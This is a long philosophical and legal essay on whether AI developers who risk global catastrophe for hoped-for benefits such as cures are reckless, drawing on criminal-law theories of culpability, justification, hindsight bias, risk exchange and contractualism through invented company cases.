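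Rosen's appeal to fairness has a similar weakness. A gambler who thinks that a run of losses makes a win more likely will usually see no good reason to give up the belief. If that were enough to excuse him, we could hardly ever criticise anybody for reasoning badly. Alvarez and Littlejohn add that refusing to excuse people who didn't know the law isn't obviously unfair, partly because it encourages people to learn what the law is.

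These arguments are persuasive, at least for a company that understands what it is risking. The bold company recognized that five billion people could die and gave those deaths too little weight, which is very close to what insufficient concern means. Having thought carefully about the decision may still make it less blameworthy. Many people inherit rules about promises or violence, but there is no settled rule about risking everyone's lives, so honest mistakes are more likely. But someone facing a completely new moral question also has an obvious reason to distrust their first answer.

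Even if Rosen is right, moral ignorance is only an excuse. The bold company would be blameless for doing something it still ought not to do, and a government would not wrong the company by stopping it.

### Suspecting that you may be wrong

The founder of the bold company probably isn't certain that his moral views are right. He knows that many thoughtful people would be horrified by his plan. Suppose he goes ahead while thinking there is a 70% chance that the gamble is acceptable and a 30% chance that it is a terrible wrong.

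Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Moral Ignorance*, note that their theory assumes a person who can see that other people's interests give him a reason not to endanger them. They then consider psychopaths, who may be unable to recognize moral reasons at all, along with people who don't recognize how strong a reason is or who mistake something else for a moral reason. The bold company clearly recognizes that it has a reason not to endanger others, but it seems not to recognize how strong that reason is.

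On their view, a person cannot be reckless about morality itself. In their example, a father has to decide whether he is morally required to kill his daughter for the family's honour. They say he can only conclude that he is or that he isn't, and that "there is no middle ground" in which he recklessly risks being wrong.

Husak argues in *Ignorance of Wrongdoing and Mens Rea* that people are uncertain about morality all the time. He is aware that letting his cat roam outdoors may be wrong, and he lets it out on some days but not others. He would treat someone who consciously disregards a substantial risk that he is acting wrongly as less culpable than someone who knows he is acting wrongly, but more culpable than someone who has no idea that he is.

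Husak is surely right that the middle ground exists. The founder with a 30% doubt is in it, and so perhaps are many people who work on AI. They can't plead moral ignorance in the ordinary sense, because they have noticed that they may be doing something terrible. If they go ahead anyway, they are gambling that their work is morally permissible, as well as gambling on its physical effects.

Husak proposes, more radically, that ignorance of wrongdoing should often clear a defendant in the same way as ignorance of fact. He illustrates this with two men who go hunting on April 30, the day before the season opens. Mr. Fact thinks it is already May 1. Mr. Law knows the date but thinks the season opens on April 30. American law may acquit Mr. Fact but generally not Mr. Law, and Husak reports that nearly all his students want to treat them alike.

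The students have a point, but the example doesn't help the bold company much. A decent person could easily be wrong about the opening date of a hunting season, which is a convention, but not about the value of other people's lives. Husak himself is reluctant to make prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that every defendant knew he was acting wrongly, and he allows that ignorance may reduce blame without removing it.

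Neither side has changed its position. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Alexander and Ferzan (2022), whose critics include Husak, describe their second book as reflecting on their theory without setting out to rethink it. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) makes a similar complaint about the philosopher David Brink, arguing that Brink's theory of culpability fails to account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is acting wrongly.

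### Convenient beliefs

So far, we have assumed that the complacent company's belief in the 0.01% is an honest mistake. But the belief is also very profitable, and people sometimes keep such beliefs by refusing to look at evidence that might contradict them.

Charles Jewell was in a Tijuana bar with a friend when a stranger offered to pay them to drive a car into the United States. The friend was suspicious and refused. Jewell looked the car over briefly, found nothing and agreed, thinking the police wouldn't find anything either. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana behind the back seat. The court convicted him of knowingly possessing it, although he had only suspected that something was wrong.

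Sarch defends such convictions in his book *Criminally Ignorant*. According to Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch argues that a person in Jewell's position commits two wrongs. He recklessly drives a car that may contain drugs, and he breaches a duty to find out about the risk he is creating. This duty applies only to people who realise that what they plan to do may be harmful. Both wrongs show disregard for the same interests, so the law can consider them together, and in some cases they make him as culpable as a smuggler who knows he is carrying drugs. That is most plausible if he could easily have checked and had no good reason not to.

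Agule objects that if recklessly carrying drugs is already a crime, a court could give Jewell a longer sentence for it without pretending that he knew. If it isn't a crime, as seems to be true of the statute he broke, people would be surprised to be convicted on the pretence that they knew. Agule also imagines that Jewell collects the car further south, in Ensenada, has no way of finding the drugs, and worries about them several times during a drive of more than 100 kilometres. His many chances to stop make him more culpable, but it seems wrong to convict him of *knowing* what was in the car. Agule therefore suspects that wilful ignorance must be more closely connected to knowledge than two missed opportunities are.

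These objections matter less for recklessness, which requires only awareness of a risk. Suppose the complacent company cancels a two-week test because its managers suspect the result would be nearer to 5% than to 0.01%. Their suspicion shows that they don't believe the lower figure. If Sarch is right, they may also be as culpable as managers who ran the test, saw the 5% and went ahead. The case would be different if the test itself were dangerous, for instance if it involved getting the model to design a pathogen, because the danger would be a good reason not to run it.

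Someone can avoid information without being wilfully ignorant. Albuquerque describes rare cases in which a person realises that she may end up ignorant but not that her ignorance may hurt anyone. For example, a manager might cut the testing budget knowing that the company will learn less about its models, but never considering that they might be dangerous. Albuquerque would criticise how he forms his beliefs but wouldn't blame him for the harm. Goodrich defends a more moderate view, on which people can be partly to blame for wrongs they commit unwittingly if their ignorance results from an earlier culpable failure to inform themselves. That seems the better answer for a manager whose job includes knowing whether the models are dangerous.

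Motivated reasoning is harder to deal with because the people involved may have suspected nothing and cancelled no test. People who want to believe something tend to accept weak evidence for it and find fault with strong evidence against it, usually without noticing. The parents in Simons's story, who told each other that they would hear a splash, sincerely believed their child was safe. If the complacent company's managers arrived at their figure of 0.01% in this way, they will fare exactly the same under a test of awareness as managers who made an innocent statistical error.

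One sign that a belief is self-serving is that all the company's mistakes favour building sooner. Another is that the company puts the risk at 0.01% for its own system and 5% for a rival's similar one. If the managers would have gone ahead even if they had believed the 5% figure, their mistake explains very little about what they did, and it would be odd for it to excuse them.

A manager can also be aware in general that money and ambition distort his judgment, even if he can't see it happening. This gives him a reason to doubt any reassuring estimate his own company produces, and he can ask people with nothing to gain to check it. If he considers asking them and decides not to because he likes the estimate he has, he is in much the same position as Jewell.

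### The charge about utilitarianism

Company leaders may also hold unusual values without deceiving themselves. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, claims that many influential people at AI companies are already drawn to total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AI systems could one day be much happier and far more numerous than people, the theory might imply that we should give them nearly all the world's resources, or accept a risk of human extinction to create them.

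A developer who thought there was just a 1% chance of creating a trillion happy artificial minds could add ten billion expected lives to the benefits, forty times the 250 million expected deaths. Any safety precaution that made those minds less likely would then look like an enormous loss. A court wouldn't have to accept how he weighed the benefits against the risks.

There is little evidence that developers actually reason this way. The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is his guess about other people's opinions. It also cites the links that several people at Anthropic have with effective altruism, a movement influenced by utilitarian ideas. These links include marriages and a shared house, which don't show that the people involved hold the same moral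 views. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. The benefits that companies promise in public are mostly cures and economic growth, which people can value without being utilitarians.

Utilitarianism does not always favour speed either. If a catastrophe wiped out humanity and left nothing sentient in its place, a total utilitarian would count the loss of every future generation as well as the deaths of everyone now alive, so she would think a 5% risk far worse than most people do. A utilitarian poses the danger the essay describes only if she also expects AI systems to be conscious and happy, and to survive us.

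Utilitarians can reply that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh lives, pleasures and future generations. The essay cites no survey for its claim that the vast majority of the public rejects their view, and a majority can be wrong, as it was when most people tolerated slavery. The essay's preferred theory, Eigenism, weights concern for others by how closely connected we are to them. That theory is also disputable, and it might make it easier for a company to risk the lives of distant strangers.

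The reply is a good reason not to treat someone as wicked for being a utilitarian, and it should make courts slow to condemn a developer whose weighing of risks and benefits is at one end of the reasonable range. It is a much weaker reason to let him act on that weighing. If thoughtful people disagree about whether a gamble is acceptable, a developer who takes it on everyone's behalf is relying on his own answer to a question he admits is open. He can rely on a controversial theory to refuse a cure for himself or donate his money to shrimp welfare, but to risk other people's lives he needs reasons that hold up even if the theory is wrong.

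## Does a risk have to be justified in fact, or taken for good reasons?

The driver whose passenger had only fainted mistakenly believed he needed to hurry. Few people would blame him, but it isn't clear whether he was justified in speeding or only had an excuse. A person can also act for a bad reason when a fact he doesn't know would have justified what he did.

English judges faced such a case in *R v Dadson* (1850). According to a timeline of police history in Top Cover, George Dadson was a parish constable in Cranbrook, Kent, watching a copse where people had been stealing wood. A man called Waters came out with some and ran, and Dadson shot him. The law let a constable shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had earlier convictions for it. Waters had such convictions, but the judges held that Dadson "was not justified in firing at Waters" because he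 had not known that Waters was committing a felony.

Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that anyone can point to another real case like it. Legal theorists have still argued about such cases since the 1970s, because they disagree about what a justification is. That disagreement matters for a developer that takes a risk that turns out to be worth taking for reasons it never considered.

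### Robinson's case for judging the deed

The American legal scholar Paul Robinson thinks an act is justified if the harm it avoids or the good it achieves outweighs the harm it does, whatever the person knew or wanted. Robinson (1996) calls this the deeds theory in *Competing Theories of Justification*. It implies that Dadson was justified.

Robinson's main argument in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* (2003) is that a criminal code has to set out in advance what people may do and also guide courts afterwards on whom to punish and how much. Citizens need rules simple enough to remember, while courts can draw whatever distinctions justice requires. A court may excuse a man who hits a stranger he mistook for an attacker, but it shouldn't announce that the law allows what he did.

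Ferzan, in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, gives an example of what Robinson's view implies for bystanders. Betty reasonably but wrongly thinks Carla is attacking her. On Robinson's view, Donald, a bystander, shouldn't throw Betty a weapon, because nobody is attacking her and Carla would suffer.

The deeds theory doesn't let people like Dadson off altogether. Westen, who takes Robinson's side, imagines that Jack maliciously sets fire to Jane's cornfield, unaware that a forest fire is approaching. The burnt field acts as a firebreak and saves the town. Jack did everything he thought he needed to do to commit arson, so a court can convict him of attempting it. The two camps so disagree mostly about which crime he committed and how severely to punish him. *Dignifying the Dadson Principle* (2017) proposes a lighter sentence for such a person, because he did protect something in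 danger.

### Acting for the right reason

George Fletcher, Robinson's opponent in the original debate, argued that a person is justified only if they do the right thing for the right reason. John Gardner developed this into a fuller theory. His *Justifications and Reasons* distinguishes the reasons there are for doing something from the reasons for which a person does it. In his view, a person is justified only if the two match.

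A brief restatement of *Justifications and Reasons* uses the example of mowing the lawn. Suppose you have stronger reasons, on balance, to mow it than to stay indoors and write. You are justified if you mow it because it is a nice day, even if you never think about the exercise you will get. But you aren't justified if you mow it at daybreak to annoy neighbours who don't deserve it, even if the lawn badly needs cutting.

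Gardner asks only that a person act for one "undefeated" reason. If the reasons for an act together outweigh the reasons against it, each of them is undefeated, including the trivial ones. The legal philosopher Andrew Simester thinks this is too lenient. In his example, a man runs at a woman, meaning to push her aside and kill somebody standing behind her. She doesn't know anyone is behind her, and kills the man just to avoid being pushed. Avoiding a push is one reason to use force, and saving the other person's life makes the reasons for force outweigh those against it, so she is justified under Gardner's test. Simester would consider her justified only if avoiding the push had been a sufficient reason by itself.

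Suppose the invented company builds its system because its engineers find the problem fascinating. That is a real reason, though a tiny one. If the cures happened to outweigh the danger, the engineers would be justified under Gardner's test but not under Simester's, because nobody may risk billions of lives for an interesting problem.

Some theorists who think a risk must be taken for good reasons would also require the person to have reasonable grounds for thinking that her reason is good enough. A company might want to cure disease, and its cures might be worth the risk, even though it never estimated the danger and wouldn't have cared if the danger had been ten times greater. It would be acting for a sufficient reason, as Simester requires, but the reason would be sufficient only by luck. Under the extra condition, the company would not be justified, which seems right.

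Gardner also answers Robinson's argument about rules. A law permitting constables to shoot felons lets them act on certain reasons they already have, but doesn't give them a new reason to shoot. People therefore don't follow a permission the way they follow a prohibition, and the law can require them to act for the right reason without confusing anyone about what is forbidden.

This answer suits self-defence better than it suits a risky industry. A victim of an attack doesn't consult the criminal code, but a company planning a launch has lawyers who consult it to find out which risks the company may take. It would be odd if two companies with identical systems were allowed different risks because one had better motives.

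### Risk and the person who knows everything

When Dadson fired, the fact he was unaware of was already true. Risk is harder to treat as a fact of this kind. Robinson agrees with Alexander and Ferzan that an observer who knew everything would see no risks. Such an observer would know whether the invented company's system was going to cause five billion deaths or none, so the 5% risk exists only for someone who knows less.

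"Justified in fact" can't mean justified in the light of every fact. If it did, every careful driver who killed somebody by accident would have taken a forbidden risk, and Darla would be allowed to play Russian roulette with her friend whenever the chamber was empty. Uwe Steinhoff, whose criticisms Westen tries to answer, imagines asking whether you may fire at random into a full theatre. Someone who thinks justification depends only on the facts would have to answer that it depends on whom you hit.

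Robinson avoids this by asking what a reasonable person would think of the risk beforehand. He says dynamiting may be justified to build a hospital, but not to entertain an explosives club. He still regards the risk as a fact about the world. If a thousand drivers pass a school at 50 miles per hour and another thousand at 30, we can expect the faster group to hurt more children, whatever the drivers believed.

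That works well for driving, because we have plenty of drivers to count. We can't release a new AI system into a thousand separate worlds and count how many survive, so any estimate of its danger depends heavily on what evidence we use and how we interpret it.

### Ferzan's three cases

Ferzan thinks that Robinson gave up the deeds theory when he defined risk in this way. She compares three people who make reasonable mistakes.

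Alex is driving when his passenger turns green and vomits. He thinks her life is in danger, so he speeds to the hospital and runs a red light, but she only has a hangover.

In a hypothetical case, Darryl shoots Carl, who is about to throw a knife at him, but a diary or Carl's past behaviour proves that Carl would have changed his mind.

Ellen is out jogging when a man runs up behind her and grabs her arm. She stabs him. He was trying to return the keys she had dropped.

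On Ferzan's reading, Robinson has to say that Alex took no prohibited risk, because a reasonable person would have done the same, and that Darryl was justified, because it would be unfair to make a victim wait until he is certain. But he says Ellen only has an excuse. Ferzan objects that the three cases have the same structure, since each person did something the facts didn't call for but acted as a reasonable person would. If reasonable appearances are enough for Alex and Darryl, they should be enough for Ellen.

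Robinson could try to separate the cases by when the crucial fact became settled. The man already had the keys when Ellen stabbed him, whereas Carl had not yet made his decision. Westen suggests a standard that might help, which judges whether force was necessary by the probabilities when the defender acted, but calculates them from everything society has learned since. By that standard, Ellen was wrong, while Darryl may have been right, at least if nobody finds a diary. But Alex was wrong too, because his passenger already had only a hangover. Robinson would have to stop defending him, along with the driver whose passenger had fainted.

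Ferzan is therefore right that Robinson's account of risk relies on evidence, but this doesn't quite make Robinson a reasons theorist. Gardner thinks that acting on a reasonable but false belief is excused, not justified, so he agrees with Robinson about Ellen. And a person can have good evidence that a risk is worth taking but take it for a different reason. The three cases show that we can't judge risks without evidence, but they don't show that motives matter.

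Much of the uncertainty about AI is like Alex's. Once a company has trained a model, the model either has dangerous tendencies or doesn't, although nobody may be able to tell which. If researchers found years later that it did, the risk at launch might count as close to certain under Westen's standard, even if the company's evidence at the time had supported an estimate of 5%. Nobody could have applied that standard at launch. A developer deciding whether to go ahead can use only the evidence available to it, which should include the results of tests it could easily have run. Otherwise, a developer could make a risk look justified by not testing.

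### Four companies

Suppose, for simplicity, that a risk is justified if taking it can be expected to save more lives than it takes. With the usual 5% chance of catastrophe, the risk is justified if the evidence supports forty years of cures, but not if it supports only ten.

Four companies go ahead with a gamble. The sound company has evidence that supports an estimate of forty years, and it believes that estimate. The lucky company has the same evidence but misreads it, expects only ten years, and thinks the gamble is wrong. The optimistic company has evidence that supports an estimate of ten years but expects forty. The cynical company also has evidence for an estimate of ten years, believes it, and knows the risk isn't worth taking.

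| Company | Deeds theory (Robinson) | Gardner | Simester | With reasonable grounds required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: justified on the evidence, and believes so | Justified | Justified if it acted for any real reason to build | Justified if its reason was enough by itself | Justified if it also had good grounds for thinking its reason was enough |
| Lucky: justified on the evidence, but doesn't believe so | Justified, but perhaps guilty of an attempt | Justified if it acted for any real reason to build | Justified if its reason was enough by itself | Unjustified |
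| Optimistic: unjustified on the evidence, but believes it is justified | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Cynical: unjustified on the evidence, and knows it | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |

All four theories condemn the optimistic and cynical companies. The optimistic company would struggle to claim an excuse, because Robinson and Gardner both tie excuses to reasonable mistakes, and its own evidence contradicted its optimism. Alexander and Ferzan judge it less harshly because they base culpability on a person's own estimates. The sound company satisfies all four theories if it built the system for the sake of the cures and had good grounds for its forecast.

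The theories disagree most about the lucky company. If its managers built the system for the cures, Gardner and Simester may have to call them justified, even though they expected to kill two people for each one they saved. That is hard to accept, which is a good argument for requiring reasonable grounds. Robinson's answer is easier to accept because he means only that the company did nothing the rules should forbid. He can still condemn its managers for attempting something terrible.

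For a government deciding which systems to allow, Robinson's approach is better. If the evidence shows that a system is worth the risk, the public shouldn't lose the cures because the managers are callous. But anyone deciding how much to blame the lucky company should treat it much like the cynical one, since its managers believed they were making the same choice. A government would also have reason to watch the lucky company's next project closely. Gardner argues that people who act for good reasons are more likely to do the right thing, and this company did the right thing because it misread its evidence.

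### Judging a gamble by how it turned out

Suppose the cynical company's system harms nobody and the cures arrive. Its managers will probably say that events have proved them right.

Westen describes a shopkeeper who shoots at a fleeing shoplifter, knowing that the law forbids it, and misses. The police come, notice a fire in a nearby apartment building and call the fire brigade, which saves many families. Everyone is glad the police came, but the shopkeeper is still guilty of attempted murder. The cynical company's managers likewise made an unjustified choice, and the cures don't change what they knew when they made it.

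A good outcome is weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose an outsider thinks a launch was equally likely to carry a 5% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. The launch would go safely 95% of the time at the higher risk and 99.99% of the time at the lower one, so a safe launch should raise his confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 51%. Ten safe launches of equally dangerous systems would raise it to about 63%, but a developer's later systems may well be more dangerous than its earlier ones.

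The law sometimes allows people to act without good grounds if they turn out to be right. Gardner mentions an English rule, in force when he was writing, under which an arrest made without reasonable suspicion could still be lawful if the offence had in fact taken place. He calls this vindication. A risky AI launch is different because the offence came before the arrest, whereas the launch turns out to be safe only after the company has decided to take the risk. The people the company endangers also haven't done anything to make it acceptable to endanger them.

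Suppose the sound company's system causes a catastrophe, even though its evidence justified the risk and it took the risk for good reasons. Robinson accepts that people will sometimes die from risks that the law is right to allow, and thinks nobody should be liable for those deaths. He also cites research by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showing that people overestimate how great a risk was once they know the harm has happened. After a disaster, people can easily pick out the warnings that mattered and forget the hundreds of others that came to nothing.

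A disaster is much stronger evidence about the size of the risk than a success is. After one, the outsider who was evenly divided between 5% and 0.01% should be more than 99% sure of the higher figure. A company that had insisted on 0.01% would have to explain why its estimate was so low. But the disaster wouldn't show what the company's managers had known or why they went ahead, and whether they were reckless depends on both.

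Criminal codes punish people more when their conduct causes harm. Robinson notes that under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessly causing a catastrophe is a felony, while the same recklessness is only a misdemeanour if no catastrophe follows. (The Code uses "catastrophe" for disasters much smaller than human extinction.) Prosecutors have to prove recklessness in either case.

Westen borrows an explanation for the difference from Plato's *Laws*. A man who tries to murder someone and fails deserves the same punishment as one who succeeds, but the community may punish him less because it is relieved that the victim survived. On this explanation, relief after a safe launch could be a reason to go easier on a reckless company, but not to call the launch justified.

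Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by giving experts only the documents written before a launch and asking how dangerous the launch looked, without telling them what happened. They could do this both for launches that went well and for those that led to accidents.

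## Whose benefits can justify a risk to others?

An AI company usually has several reasons for building a system. Its investors want a return, its engineers enjoy the work, and its managers know that the product might save lives. Some of these reasons are better than others, and some concern benefits that the people in danger will never receive. A person may risk their own life for a thrill, but that thrill does little to justify risking the life of someone who doesn't share it.

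### Wanting profit and knowing about cures

Simons reports that Alexander and Ferzan sort reasons for acting into five grades. An evil reason makes a person much more culpable, an antisocial reason makes her somewhat more culpable, and a trivial reason makes no difference. A decent reason greatly reduces her culpability without justifying what she did, and a weighty reason clears her because it justifies or excuses what she did.

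The driver approaching the parked van could have anything from a very bad to a very good reason for not slowing down. He might want to terrify whoever is behind the van, get away from a burglary, be on time for lunch, see his daughter's school play, or save a bleeding passenger.

Profit could be a better or worse reason for putting others at risk, depending on what the money is for. A company that needs revenue to pay its staff has a decent reason to sell its product, while a founder who wants a second billion probably has a trivial one. Neither reason would justify a 5% chance of killing most people.

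But a company that wants only profit may still know that its system could cure diseases. In their model jury instructions, Alexander and Ferzan count the reasons that moved a person and also "any other reason that might justify his conduct of which he is aware". Jurors would weigh the cures by how good they would be and how likely the company thought they were, even if nobody there cared about them. Alexander and Ferzan therefore have to treat two companies alike if both believe the same things about the same system, even if one wants to cure diseases and the other wants only profit.

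We often think the same way about other professions. A surgeon who operates only for the fee isn't reckless if she knows the operation is her patient's best chance.

Segev (2025), in *Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law*, describes a popular rival view that a person's culpability depends on her final reasons for acting, meaning what she wants for its own sake. A mercy killer and a contract killer may both intend somebody's death, but the mercy killer seems much less culpable because he wants to end suffering. Suppose the contract killer knows that his victim is in agony and longs to die. Under Alexander and Ferzan's rule, this knowledge would count in his favour, but on the rival view it wouldn't, because he kills for the money.

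Alexander and Ferzan's rule seems right for deciding whether a company may go ahead, since a patient's life matters just as much whoever saves it. But the company's motives affect how likely the cures are. If it wants only profit, it will probably abandon medicine as soon as advertising pays better. If such a company is honest, it should therefore assign the cures a lower probability, which gives them less weight even under this generous rule.

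Lenman, in *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), considers a principle under which the aims an action is consistent with matter morally, whatever the person intends. A company that wants only profit might satisfy this principle if someone devoted to curing disease could have acted the same way. But such a person wouldn't skip a cheap safety test to launch a week earlier, because she would want her patients to live long enough to be cured.

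### Deborah and Frankie

Even careful driving occasionally kills people, so a driver needs some reason to be on the road. Alexander and Ferzan imagine Deborah, who drives carefully but gets only the slightest enjoyment from it. They think it is a close call whether that justifies the risk. Frankie drives just as carefully, but she is on her way to murder somebody. They conclude that her driving is reckless even apart from the murder, because nobody else benefits from the trip and her own benefit has no social value.

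Simons thinks that other people's consent can justify Deborah's driving, if other drivers and pedestrians wouldn't object to safe driving for very slight reasons. He agrees about Frankie, but then supposes that she drives instead of cycling because she can drop a friend at the store on the way. That small benefit to someone else probably justifies the driving, though not the murder.

Simons also discusses a man who gives his hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping that the plane will crash. If the man has no reason to think this plane is less safe than any other, many people in her position would gladly accept the ticket. The risk may therefore be justifiable although his reason for imposing it is vile. But Simons thinks the public would be much less likely to accept even a very small risk of a loaded gun going off while Frankie walked to her victim's house with it strapped to her back.

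These replies work because the risks are tiny. If Frankie's trip had a 5% chance of killing most of the town, giving a friend a lift wouldn't come close to justifying it. A company that imposes such a risk can't rely on a minor public benefit or assume that nobody would mind.

A large benefit may not be enough to justify a risk either. Simons, in *Negligence*, compares Amy, who speeds to hospital with a child she reasonably thinks needs emergency care, with Beatrice, who speeds to a business meeting. Beatrice reasonably believes that if she misses the meeting, a new health care system will start late and several people may die. Beatrice may save more lives than Amy, yet only Amy seems justified in speeding.

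One explanation is that anybody on the road may one day have a sick child in the car, so other drivers have reason to want a rule that lets Amy hurry. Few of them will ever need to hurry to a meeting like Beatrice's. An AI company is more like Beatrice. It hopes to save lives through a long series of trials and approvals, and most of the people it endangers will never be in its position.

### A fair exchange of risks

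The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed this idea of exchange. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. The repairman would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in would cause 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him.

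Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that good enough reasons can override it. He argues that if we could endanger a person only when she gained more than she risked, we would have to stop nearly all traffic, since most drivers who pass your house are of no use to you. But you can let them drive past your house if they let you drive past theirs. You can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, you may live near a factory whose product you never buy, while people near another factory breathe fumes from making things you do buy.

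Such exchanges can still be grossly unequal. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than if it had left. He concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". On his view, the company has to justify exposing each person to the risk, and can't just show that the total benefits are greater than the total harm.

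The invented company's 5% gamble is a terrible deal for a farmer who lives two days' travel from the nearest clinic. If a catastrophe would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people, the gamble gives him about a 3% chance of being killed. He will probably never receive the cures, and he can't impose a similar risk on the company because he has no AI system to launch.

A woman with a disease that will soon kill her has a 50% chance of a cure if the launch goes ahead. She might choose the launch even at a much higher risk, but her gain would not benefit the farmer.

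Hansson allows us to exchange different kinds of risk, so the company could reply that the farmer benefits from other technologies, such as vaccines and mobile phones, that put other people at risk. But few people would think a phone is a fair exchange for a 3% chance of being killed. To meet Hansson's condition, the company would have to give the farmer more, for instance by paying for clinics and supplying the cures there at cost, and even that might not be enough.

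### Prospects and outcomes

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is another way of taking individuals seriously. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and the strongest individual objection normally wins. We can't kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

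The popular story of the Ford Pinto, which Simons calls mythical, shows how contractualism differs from adding up totals. In the story, Ford calculated that strengthening 12.5 million fuel tanks would cost $11 per car, or $137.5 million in total. It valued the deaths, burns and wrecked cars this would prevent at $49.5 million, so it left the tanks alone. A contractualist compares the losses of individuals, and no individual loses $137.5 million. If customers bear the cost, each loses $11, which gives them a far weaker objection than someone who would burn to death.

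Most risks are imposed before anyone knows who will be hurt, and contractualists disagree about how to weigh these risks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses air travel as an example. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm.

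Some contractualists, including Johann Frick, judge a principle by each person's prospects before the event. A one-in-a-million risk is trivial compared with losing the chance to fly, so they would allow flying. Others judge a principle by its expected outcome. On that view, it seems flying should be banned, because somebody will almost certainly be maimed and that person's objection is far stronger than a passenger's.

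Neither judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand nor judging it by the eventual outcome works in every case. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses a field where a hundred labourers are about to work and one will certainly step on a mine. You can remove the mine, but you will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the explosion. Judged by prospects, each labourer has a 1% chance of a harm ten times as bad as yours, so his objection is only a tenth as strong as yours and you may leave the mine there, which seems callous. The same test might allow painful experiments on a few randomly chosen people, since everyone could expect to gain from the research before the selection was made.

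But judging by outcomes also has problems. Suikkanen describes a case of Frick's in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of being healthy and a 0.1% chance of dying. Most people would choose the riskier vaccine, but a contractualist who looks only at outcomes has to reject it, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

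In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), James presents this as a general dilemma. Contractualists have trouble justifying most public policy if they consider outcomes, but if they consider only prospects, it becomes unclear how their theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but now favours prospects.

Both tests give strange results for the invented company. Judged by prospects, the dying woman has a stronger objection than the farmer, because she loses a 50% chance of survival if the company holds back, while he faces a 3% chance of being killed if it goes ahead. Since contractualists don't add objections together, the company could justify itself by pointing to her alone, even if nobody else gained anything. Frick can avoid this result by adding that the number of people in danger also matters, because he thinks contractualism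 captures only one of the things that make an act right.

Judging by outcomes doesn't clearly protect the farmer either. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if at least one person will almost certainly suffer it. With air travel, the expected number of people hit is about ten. The invented company would cause 250 million deaths on average, but there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer says even people who judge by outcomes may discount such a harm, though they disagree about how. A test that bans flying might therefore be more lenient toward a company that could kill most people, which can't be right.

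A better objection comes from Scanlon's own theory, which tests whether people could reject a general principle, not just a single launch. If every company may take a 5% risk of catastrophe for the sake of large benefits, and the risks are independent, a catastrophe is more likely than not after 14 launches. The farmer can certainly reject that principle, and so can most patients. The company could propose allowing only one launch, but then it would have to explain why that launch should be its own.

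Suikkanen combines the two tests by letting people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have to live under. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek has similarly argued that a risk deprives people of safe options even if it never harms them. On such views, the farmer has a complaint even if the launch goes well, though a less serious one than if it had killed him.

Future people are harder to fit into a theory based on individual complaints. If a catastrophe killed most people, children born to the survivors would inherit a ruined world without having received any cures. If it killed everybody, there would be no later generations to complain, so the theory may ignore one of the worst things about extinction. The benefits to future people are easier to assess, because someone born a century from now will probably have the cures whether the company launches this year or ten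 years later. Haste would therefore bring her almost no benefit to weigh against the great deal she could lose.

### Compensation

Endörfer's main argument concerns what we owe Jeb after the accident. If only his prospects matter, it is hard to explain why we owe him more than the value of a one-in-a-million risk. If a lost arm is worth $1 million in compensation, Jeb would get one dollar. Endörfer finds this callous and argues that people who permit a dangerous but useful activity should compensate its victims for what they actually suffer.

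That rule makes sense for AI systems that help criminals empty bank accounts, because a company can insure itself and pay the victims. It can't promise this for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. If the farmer is owed anything for the risk of being killed, he has to get it beforehand.

### Asking people

The most direct way to find out whether people accept a risk is to ask them. Hansson points out that nothing would get done if everyone had a veto, since you could stop your neighbours from driving and they could stop you from heating your house with coal. Society would collapse without millions of small risks like these, but it has managed without taking a 5% chance of killing most people. Hansson's point therefore isn't a good argument against asking people about that risk.

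Perhaps it is enough that people would agree if they were well informed and impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two versions of this idea, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would think themselves equally likely to be anyone and would choose whatever gave the best average result. On his version, they would accept the company's gamble if the cures saved 25 million lives a year for forty years, but not for only ten. The philosopher John Rawls gave them no probabilities and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. In the invented case, somebody dies early whether or not the company launches, so it isn't obvious what they would choose on Rawls's version.

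Whether people would hypothetically consent to a risk depends on which rule for handling risk we assume they follow. A company can also claim hypothetical consent without asking anyone who might refuse, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

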